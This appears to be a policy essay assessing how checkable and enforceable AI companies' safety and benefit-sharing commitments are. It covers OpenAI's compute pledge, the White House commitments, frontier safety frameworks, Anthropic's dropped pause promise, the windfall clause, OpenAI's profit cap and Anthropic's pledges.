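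The promise contained a number but could still be read in two ways. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by then. It might have meant to reserve 20,000 of them for the team for all four years, or to give the team one year's use of 20,000 chips spread over four years, which is only 5,000 chips at a time. Even under the first reading, the team's share would have shrunk as OpenAI grew. If the company later had a million chips, 20,000 would be 2 percent.

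The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and never gave it anything close to 20 percent.

OpenAI could have argued that it wasn't late, since the four years had barely begun. A quarterly minimum would have exposed any shortfall by the end of 2023, while the team still existed and could complain. The announcement also didn't name anyone to settle disputes over chips. It didn't commit OpenAI to publishing what the team received either, so outsiders had to rely on anonymous sources for that figure.

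### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies agreed to give "significant attention" to dangers such as biological weapons, and to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". An employee would struggle to prove that a company had paid too little attention to a danger. The commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful" than the company's current best, so they don't cover a new model that is no more powerful but easier to misuse.

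Even the clearer promises leave room for argument. The companies agreed to report on the safety tests for "all new significant model public releases", but set no deadline. In March 2025, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, calling the release experimental, and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later. Anyone accusing Google of a breach would have had to argue that an experimental release counted and that three weeks was too long.

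The promise to empower trust and safety teams could be rewritten like this:

> Before releasing any model that it trained with more computing power than its previous release, the company will give the head of safety testing at least 15 working days with the final version. If the head objects in writing, only the chief executive can approve the release, and must first send the board written reasons. Within 30 days of the release, the company will publish how many days the testing team had, whether the head objected and who approved the release. The company will announce any change to this promise 60 days in advance, and no change will apply to a model already in testing. Staff can report a breach to the board's safety committee, which will reply within five working days and before the release.

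This version has all six features, but its trigger can miss dangerous models, because a company can make a model more dangerous without using more computing power to train it. "Any model that poses new risks" would cover more of them, but staff and managers would argue every time about whether a model qualified. A company could also technically keep the promise by giving the team 15 days but nobody to run the tests. Requiring a minimum number of testers would help, but it would make the promise longer and add more details to get wrong.

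### Scoring the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting a phrase from the original text. They scored all 16 companies on these indicators, using evidence from what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole group discussed the rest. Two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half. Both researchers had studied the wording closely, so their disagreements suggest how much trouble an employee and a manager would have agreeing.

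The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent, and Apple the lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who stole them could run the model without the company's safeguards. The average score on this was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators.

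These scores measure public disclosure. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate evidence in a company's own publications, so a company with excellent security would score zero if it had published no description of it. Companies have good reason to keep their defences secret from thieves, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. Other scores are probably too high. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because several of them make no models that generate either and got full marks automatically. The 53 percent average therefore doesn't measure how many of their promises companies kept.

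Employees often have information that wasn't available to the study. Someone on the security team knows whether the company has a programme to detect insiders stealing model weights, even if no outsider does. Staff reports are therefore most valuable for commitments that a company can't safely describe in public. An outside auditor could also confirm that the programme exists without publishing how it works.

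The White House tried again in September 2026, when executives from six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord calling for internal safety controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to receive the reports. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The outside auditor is still an improvement on 2023, and staff at these companies can now ask who the auditor is and when the board committee last heard from that auditor.

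### Three current safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks are far more detailed than either White House document. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies that had one. The table compares three of these frameworks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A capability threshold, such as AI that fits two years of earlier AI progress into one | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | A "Critical Capability Level", with an alert threshold before it |
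| Action | Keep current protections, publish Risk Reports and pursue public safety goals | Add safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | Bring the risk to an "acceptable level" |
| Date | Reports every three to six months; target dates for goals | Before release at High; during development at Critical | Assessment before a new frontier model's first external release |
| Decision-maker | A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance; the board and trustees approve certain reports | OpenAI's leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The Launch Review forum approves releases |
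| Amendment | Published versions with a log of changes | Can revise it, and can relax requirements if a rival releases a risky model | Periodic review; the approach "may change" |
| Reporting a breach | Dedicated policy with an anonymous channel | Raising Concerns Policy | Google's general channels |

Anthropic's framework is easiest to check where it requires the company to publish something. If six months pass without a Risk Report, anyone can see that Anthropic has missed the deadline. The framework is much weaker on what happens after a report contains bad findings. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a report could find the risk unacceptably high and still justify releasing the model.

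Some of Anthropic's safety goals are much easier for staff to check than others. In February 2026, it set a goal to build an internal method of getting past its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. By 1 January 2027, the method had to find at least as much as all the outside hackers Anthropic pays to look for such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing the two sets of findings. That is a good commitment, though Anthropic assessed the result itself. Another goal was to launch "moonshot" security research projects, which a company can meet even if the projects produce nothing.

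Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies heavily on the word "acceptable", and the company decides what is acceptable partly by looking at competitors. It reasons that releasing a model adds little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. It can also secure a model's weights below the recommended level if it judges the lower level adequate, for example because it matches the protection that similar models have. Google (2026) names the release forum in its annual responsibility report, but the forum is a group, so an employee still has to find out who made the decision. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's assessment, welcomes the April update's stronger security but calls its governance section thin.

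OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) faced a serious test in August 2026. It says the company should halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity until it has specified good enough safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also from OpenAI, disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, but went ahead with some training and testing of Astra under tighter security.

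An employee who thought OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra would have struggled to prove a breach. OpenAI had concluded only that Astra "may" have reached the Critical level, and the framework leaves it to OpenAI to decide whether a model has reached that level.

One rule in the same announcement is much easier to check. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Anyone with a log of alarms and pauses could check whether the teams followed the rule.

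### When a rival lowers the standard

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its requirements in response to competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce that it was relaxing its requirements, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

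Such clauses exist for a sensible reason. If a dangerous model is already available to everyone, holding back a second one costs the company sales and may protect nobody. But suppose three companies have the same clause and one releases a risky model. The second can then relax its safeguards a little, and the third can cite both to relax its own. The most careless company would set the standard for all three, even though each was keeping its promise.

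Public notice at least gives staff a chance to object before a company relaxes its safeguards. A stronger clause would also require the company to publish its evidence that a rival's model is equally dangerous, and to restore the safeguards once the rival improves its own.

### Google's weapons pledge

Companies can also withdraw a promise. Google's AI Principles, which Sundar Pichai published in June 2018 after the Maven protest, listed four kinds of AI that Google would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated international norms. Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

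Google removed the whole list on 4 February 2025, the same day Google DeepMind published the second version of its safety framework. In the new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. They also wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people.

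Competition doesn't justify dropping a limit set on moral grounds, since competitors were already building weapons in 2018. The argument about general-purpose technology is better, because a model that reads documents for both hospitals and armies has no single "principal purpose", so the old wording had become hard to apply. But Google could have made a narrower promise about particular uses instead of removing the list.

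The change weakened the employees who opposed Google's classified Pentagon deal in April 2026. If the pledge had still been in force, they could have asked Google to explain how the deal complied with it. Google would have had to defend the deal, probably by arguing that Gemini's main purpose isn't to injure people, and it might have won that argument. Instead, staff had to persuade Google to adopt a limit it had already rejected.

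### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally consisted of if-then promises. If a model reached a dangerous level of capability, the company would need stronger safeguards before it went further. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's statement that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic changed the promise to pause over time, as both its own record of changes and Williams and Freund show.

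| Version | Pausing |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Required if safeguards fall behind, except in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Still implied, but Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival is about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause; many of the stronger safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |
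| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic states that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should |

Anthropic (2026) explained the February rewrite partly by saying that it had expected tests to show clearly when a model passed a threshold, but they often didn't. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer use those tests to show that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

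Anthropic's other reasons included that federal safety rules hadn't arrived and that some of the strongest safeguards looked impossible for one company to build. It cited a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

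The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid finding danger, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force an expensive pause. Williams and Freund consider this a real problem, and they grew more positive about the rewrite. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and gave up only promises about future ones.

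The timing is harder to defend. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, but that it was becoming difficult to rule this out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to set out the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement. Anthropic had voluntarily published a similar report on Opus 4.6, so it wasn't avoiding the question. Still, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had removed a badly designed rule or one that was about to become inconvenient.

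Anthropic had done something similar in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next level of security had to withstand, eight days before announcing that the new level was in force. In 2024, it admitted finishing a round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. Only a specific deadline could have exposed a three-day breach, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it. But if a company relaxes a rule whenever it becomes difficult to follow, staff can't rely on the rule when they most need it.

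thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund reply that the commitment was always conditional, but they accept that Anthropic let people believe otherwise. The exception was in a footnote, while the promise was in the description of the whole policy. An employee who relies on a promise should read the footnotes before an argument starts.

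Anthropic had published nine versions of the policy by July 2026, five of them that year. Some revision is reasonable because the field changes so fast, and a company that could never amend its commitments would make very few. A good amendment rule would require the company to announce a weaker version 60 days before it takes effect, list everything it had weakened, and keep the old rules for any model already in training. The rule might also require consent from someone who doesn't profit from the change, though that depends on how the company is governed.

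Nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it delayed its next model, so it didn't need the promise to slow down. But the delay is entirely at its leaders' discretion. Amodei said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Employees who think January is too soon need to know what would satisfy him. If Anthropic published the tests that the new safeguards must pass, and did so before anyone knew the results, employees could check its decision against them.

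### When the law can hold a company to its promise

A promise to the public is rarely a contract, because a contract usually needs particular people to accept an offer and give something in return. Promises to employees are more likely to qualify, but companies can often withdraw those too. In the 1980s, the telephone company Pacific Bell promised its managers other positions if it eliminated their jobs, but ended the policy in 1992. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that an employer may end such an open-ended policy after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and doesn't interfere with vested benefits.

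Staff with enough bargaining power can put a promise into their own contracts. Executives often have a "good reason" clause, which lets them resign with severance pay or extra stock if the company cuts their role. A researcher hired to lead a safety team could ask for a similar clause that applies if the team's computing power falls below a stated amount. The clause wouldn't force the company to provide the computing power, but the researcher would lose less money by leaving.

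Under consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies' deceptive claims that matter to people's decisions, and it has often done so over broken privacy promises. California's law can reach further. In 2002, the state's Supreme Court let a lawsuit proceed over Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, because the statements could count as commercial speech. An AI company that advertises safety tests it isn't doing could face a similar claim. But since California voters changed the law in 2004, private plaintiffs in such cases must show that they lost money or property.

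Securities law protects investors, and courts applying it distinguish statements of fact from statements of aspiration. Shareholders sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive broke the company's published code of ethics. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017, calling such codes "inherently aspirational". A company therefore takes a much greater risk if it falsely says "We tested this model for 15 days" than if it falsely says "We are committed to rigorous testing". A promise can still be fraudulent if the company never intended to keep it.

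SB 53 goes further than these general laws by making it a legal duty to follow the published framework. It also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is very little for a company worth more than a trillion dollars, though a public finding that it broke the law would hurt it more. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish any significant change within 30 days and give its reasons, which don't have to meet any standard.

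Employees also need to check which document the law covers. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. If a promise appears only in the voluntary document, breaking it may not violate SB 53's duty to follow the published framework. Someone reporting a skipped test should cite the legal framework first if both documents require the test.

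Legal duties can also lead a company to bring back something it has dropped. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking AI's ability to manipulate people as a category in its Preparedness Framework, and said it would address the problem through its terms of service. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly to meet the EU's code of practice, includes risk levels for harmful manipulation.

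A lawsuit filed on 12 November 2026 relies on company leaders' statements about the dangers of AI rather than on their promises. Nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the suit uses California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

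The warnings may help show that the companies knew about the danger, but knowing about a danger isn't itself illegal. The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property themselves. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement if it had to divert its own resources to deal with the harmful practice, which may help them. Even so, it would be extraordinary for a court to halt an entire line of research.

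The suit also gives executives a reason to stop warning the public, much as SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks. The California law limits how much companies can leave out by listing subjects that every framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, but it lets each company choose its own thresholds.

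## Commitments to disclose economic effects and share the gains

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, but not what they know about AI's effects on jobs. A company that forecasts the loss of 200,000 insurance jobs can keep the forecast private. Employees who object are in a weak position because they know the product well but understand little about the labour market.

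Some promises work even if nobody inside the company understands the labour market. A company can promise to publish data on how people use its models, so that outside economists can study the effects. It can also agree in advance to give away part of its profits above some very high level. It would owe that money regardless of how many jobs AI had destroyed.

### What the companies count

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on what people do with Claude. Anthropic wants it to show economic effects early enough for researchers and policymakers to prepare. Each report starts with a sample of real use. For the March report, Anthropic (2026) sampled use from 5 to 12 February.

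A system called Clio has Claude read the conversations and assign them to categories, so that researchers can work with totals instead of people's chats. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) describes the original method, in which Clio matches conversations to tasks in O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. Clio also labels how the person and the model worked together. For example, it counts as automation when an insurance clerk pastes in a file and asks for a finished assessment, and as augmentation when the clerk writes a draft and asks what is missing.

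The January report added what Anthropic (2026) calls "primitives", which are measures based on Claude's answers to set questions about anonymised transcripts. These cover how complex the task was, how much autonomy Claude had and whether it succeeded. Claude is therefore assessing its own work, without seeing any mistakes that people found after the transcript ended.

OpenAI takes a similar approach in *How people are using ChatGPT*, which summarises a study in which OpenAI economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million conversations. The HBS AI Institute, which puts the sample at about 1.1 million, stresses that nobody on the research team saw the content of any message. A model classified the messages. The study covered only consumer plans, so it would have excluded all use under a plan that an insurer bought for its claims department.

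### Usage is not employment

Suppose 10,000 conversations in one week match the task of assessing insurance claims. They could come from 200 clerks who each used the model 50 times, or from 10,000 customers checking whether their insurer had underpaid them. Even if every user was a clerk, the count would be the same whether the insurer dismissed staff, took on more claims or let everyone finish work earlier. And if the insurer switched to a rival's model, its conversations would no longer appear in the Index, even though the clerks' jobs would still be changing.

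Researchers can turn usage into a score for each occupation, but only by making some large assumptions. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) explains "penetration", a measure that Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory built. They score each task by how much people use Claude for it at work, multiply that score by a factor between 0.5 and 1 that is higher when people hand the task over completely, and then average the results, weighting each task by its share of working time.

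In the earlier example, writing took up 24 of a clerk's 60 minutes, or 40 percent. If writing gets the full score, the job scores 40 percent when clerks hand their writing over to Claude entirely, and 20 percent when they use Claude only to improve their own drafts. The difference comes entirely from how a model labelled the conversations, and neither figure is a forecast of job losses.

The paper also warns that a benchmark researchers might use to check Anthropic's measure went into building that measure, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. Outsiders could find this problem only because Anthropic publishes enough for them to reproduce the numbers.

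In June, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had been unable to see Claude's effects outside user sessions. It had launched a survey in April asking people how AI was changing their work and prospects. That should help, but a survey of users will probably miss workers whose employers automated their jobs before they had tried Claude. In the June report, Anthropic also changed how it samples conversations and added a new way of classifying what they produce. These changes are improvements, but they make it harder to tell whether a difference between two reports reflects a change in the economy or in the method.

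To find a model's effect on employment, an economist would need to match the dates when employers adopted it with payroll records. AI companies have the adoption dates but mostly lack the payroll records. A programme that never combines the two can be honest, careful and useful, but it can't show how AI affects employment, which is what worries most people.

### Who decides what gets published

Anthropic's employees write the Index, and Anthropic decides what goes into it. The January edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index Report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), thanks a long list of colleagues that ends with three of the company's co-founders, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. This doesn't mean that they changed anything, but a researcher with an embarrassing finding would presumably know that Amodei, the chief executive, might read it before publication.

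OpenAI has invited in more outsiders. It says its economists in residence join its research team part-time to lead their own work. In June it also opened an Economic Research Exchange for academics. Each project gets $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and access to approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. The topics are the right ones, and include the occupations in which workers are actually being displaced.

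OpenAI (2026) promises researchers independence in how they design and analyse a study, but they must share interim findings with the company and publish through an "agreed OpenAI review path". The review is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are reasonable things to check, but "appropriate context" could cover almost any objection to an unwelcome result. The call for proposals sets no deadline for the review and mentions no appeal.

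OpenAI's announcement also requires only "at least one written output", which can be a memo. An economist who found that ChatGPT had cut the pay of junior translators could meet this requirement with a memo to OpenAI that the public never sees. Nothing suggests that this has happened, and researchers' contracts may be stricter than the announcement. But six months earlier, WIRED's sources had complained that OpenAI was reluctant to publish bad news about jobs, and these terms allow it to keep such findings private.

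### The windfall clause

A windfall clause depends only on a company's profits, so it avoids arguments about what AI has done to employment, which would continue even with better data. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate a rising share of their profits if those profits became enormous relative to world output. Cullen O'Keefe was also working on policy at OpenAI, as Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* mentions, and OpenAI helped fund the research. No leading AI company appears to have signed such a clause.

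The clause works like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice of profit. The report's illustrative rates are:

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of that slice the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The report's own example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. Its profit is a little under 2 percent of world output. The company owes:

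- nothing on the first $268 billion
- 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion
- 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion

The total is $488.12 billion, or just under 10 percent of the profit, enough to give $20,000 each to about 24 million people. That is a very large donation, but the world has more than three billion workers. If the company had earned its $5 trillion by replacing a large part of them, the donation could give $20,000 to only a small fraction of those replaced.

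The thresholds are set as shares of world output, so they keep pace with economic growth. They are also very high. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed $120 billion. At $200 billion in profit, it would owe $800 million, or 0.4 percent. The 20 percent rate would start at $1.2 trillion, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had earned that large a share of world output.

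The clause can therefore miss the harm its proponents have in mind. If five companies sell equally good agents to insurers, competition may push the price down until none of them makes much money. The insurers' clerks would still lose their jobs, and the gains would go to the insurers and their customers, but the AI companies would owe nothing under the clause.

### Ways out of the promise

A company that owed $488 billion would have a strong incentive to avoid paying, and might move its profits to a subsidiary that hadn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would write the clause to bind the parent company and count the profits of everything it controls, so that moving profits within the group wouldn't reduce what it owes.

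A company that had signed might also sell its AI to one that hadn't. Proponents of the clause reply that the sale price would itself count as profit. Suppose the technology is worth $9 trillion and the clause would take two-thirds of that, leaving shareholders with $3 trillion. Selling it for $9 trillion would trigger the same donation, and selling it for less would leave shareholders worse off than keeping it. This argument is sound for a finished product with a known value. It is weaker early on, when nobody knows what the technology is worth, or if the researchers resign and build the next version at a new company. Resigning seems the easier way to avoid the clause, since much of an AI company's value is in its staff and the clause can't bind people who have left.

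O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company couldn't cancel a windfall clause on its own before it had to pay, because the clause would be a contract with whoever was to distribute the money. American courts also tend to enforce promises to charity, though in California and New York someone must first have acted on the promise, for example by setting up a body to hand out the money. Shareholders who thought the donation too generous would have about three years from signing to challenge it.

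But the two parties to a contract can agree to end it. If the company chooses the directors of the body that receives the money, it is in effect on both sides of the contract. An independent recipient with its own lawyers would be much harder to persuade to end the contract.

Even then, suing might not achieve much. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that the law has no satisfactory remedy if a developer breaks the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues share some of this worry, because any company that owed the money would by definition be among the most powerful organisations in the world. They suggest giving the distributors shares in the company, having the company pay the distributors' legal fees, and giving them access to any AI that would help the company in court.

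### The cost of signing

The expected cost of signing early is small compared with the eventual payments, because a dollar due in 41 years is worth only about two cents today at a discount rate of 10 percent a year. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, gives the example of a company with a 1 percent chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060 and then owing $488.12 billion a year for ever. It puts the cost in 2019 at $649 million, using a discount rate of about 10 percent. Recalculating at exactly 10 percent gives about $1.1 billion.

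The legal case for the clause also depends on its expected cost, because directors have to act in the company's interests and courts judge a decision by what it seemed likely to cost at the time. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, over 50 times investors' valuation of the whole company earlier that year. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the grant was reasonable when Facebook made it, and that adopting a windfall clause would be too.

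Signing the clause becomes more expensive as a windfall becomes more likely, so the companies most likely to earn one have the least reason to sign. The cost has surely risen since 2019 for an AI company already worth more than a trillion dollars. Anthropic and OpenAI could at least justify such a promise more easily under the law because they are public benefit corporations.

Investors might also prefer a competitor that hasn't signed. To address this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company donate non-voting shares instead of cash, and give new investors preferred shares that get paid first. Raising money would then cost the company no more than it costs a rival. Existing shareholders, who at AI companies include much of the staff, would bear the loss instead. O'Keefe and colleagues say that if a clause can't avoid distorting companies' incentives, it may not be worth having.

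*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause would mainly benefit a company's managers, because they would direct money that would otherwise have gone to shareholders, and that this could make them race harder. One answer is to keep managers away from the money, and O'Keefe and colleagues list ways to do that, including having the public elect some of the people who distribute it. But they also suggest letting companies influence the spending as an incentive to sign, and the objection becomes stronger the more a company uses that influence.

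O'Keefe and colleagues agree that government taxes on the profits might be better. They prefer the clause for now because it needs the consent of a few companies rather than a political majority, and because one country's tax mostly benefits its own citizens.

### OpenAI's Charter and its profit cap

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An employee would find it very hard to show that OpenAI had broken the promise, which doesn't specify who has to benefit, by how much or by when. Executives can argue that selling a cheap, useful product to hundreds of millions of people benefits everyone.

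The profit cap was much more precise. When OpenAI created a commercial arm in 2019, it limited first-round investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. This was the closest a leading AI company has come to a windfall clause, and O'Keefe and colleagues cited it as a precedent.

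OpenAI abolished the cap before it had time to matter. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had arranged for the cap to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would have doubled it about every four years. Instead, the October 2025 reorganisation gave investors ordinary shares with no upper limit on returns, and gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, its 26 percent stake. The foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

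Whether the public lost by this depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. For simplicity, suppose investors had put in $10 billion under a single 100-times cap, so they could take out at most $1 trillion. The table excludes the warrant.

| Total paid out by OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
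| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

Under these assumptions, the foundation does better with shares if OpenAI is very successful, but far worse if AGI makes OpenAI worth many trillions of dollars, which is the outcome the cap was meant for. Whether the change to shares looks good for the foundation therefore depends on how likely one thinks that outcome is.

OpenAI's employees were badly placed to defend the cap. It limited their own returns as well as the investors', so those who expected an enormous payout gained from its removal. The investors' contracts were also private, and most staff couldn't have checked what the limits were by 2025.

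*Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since been exploring other ways to share its profits and deal with disruption to jobs. Because OpenAI is only exploring these options, its employees can't hold it to them.

### Anthropic's pledges and its fund

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and the value of that pledge has grown with the company. In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder's wealth, which would make the pledge worth about $21 billion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that it was worth $112 billion by the time of the listing in November.

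The founders can still withdraw their pledges. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force. The founders haven't settled when they will give, how much at a time or to whom, so a founder who had given nothing by 2040 would not have broken the pledge.

Employees' donations are a firmer commitment. About half the staff take part in a programme in which Anthropic matches the shares they pledge, three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion, which would bring roughly $53 billion in matching stock. Many of them can't give away most of their shares until the spring. Once they put shares into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose donor recommends where the money goes, they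 can't take them back. But no law requires such a fund to pay out anything in a given year, so the money can stay there long after donors have fulfilled their pledges.

The largest piece is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which received 5 percent of the company's shares (846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November). According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or directly pay particular groups of people, and it could tackle problems such as disruption to workers' jobs. Anthropic puts the total for the fund, the pledges and the match at roughly 20 percent of its shares, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

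The board may also add another 2 percent of the company's shares to the fund for every 50 percent that the company's value rises above a baseline. This resembles a variant that O'Keefe and colleagues considered promising, in which a company's market value triggers the donation instead of its profits. Anyone can look up a share price, and managers can't push it down without upsetting their shareholders.

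The baseline is reportedly the $83 offer price, which would put the first step at $124.50. The wording doesn't make clear whether each later step adds half of the original price or 50 percent of the previous step. At a share price of $415, the first reading would mean eight steps and another 16 percent of the company, while the second would mean three steps and another 6 percent. Anthropic has said it will publish more about the milestones.

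The word "may" matters more than the ambiguity, because it leaves additions to the board's discretion. The board could add nothing at $415 and break no promise. The fund is also a company that Anthropic wholly owns, with no published timetable for giving. Anthropic chose this form for flexibility, and it allows kinds of payment that an ordinary charity would struggle to make. But it also means that Anthropic made its promise to a company it owns, a weakness that an independent distributor would fix.

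| Commitment | What triggers it | Who can change it | Could an employee detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Influence over AGI | OpenAI | Hardly ever, because it has no measure of benefit |
| OpenAI's former profit cap | An investor's return reaching the limit | OpenAI and its investors, who replaced it in 2025 | Only with access to private contracts |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares | Nothing; it already owns them | The foundation can sell, and new share issues shrink its percentage | Partly, since US nonprofits publish tax returns that list their grants |
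| Anthropic founders' pledge | Nothing specific | Each founder | No, because it has no deadline |
| Anthropic's match for staff | An employee's pledge | Anthropic, for future pledges | Yes, for the employee's own shares |
| Additions to Anthropic's fund | A 50% rise in value | Anthropic's board | No, because the board may decline |

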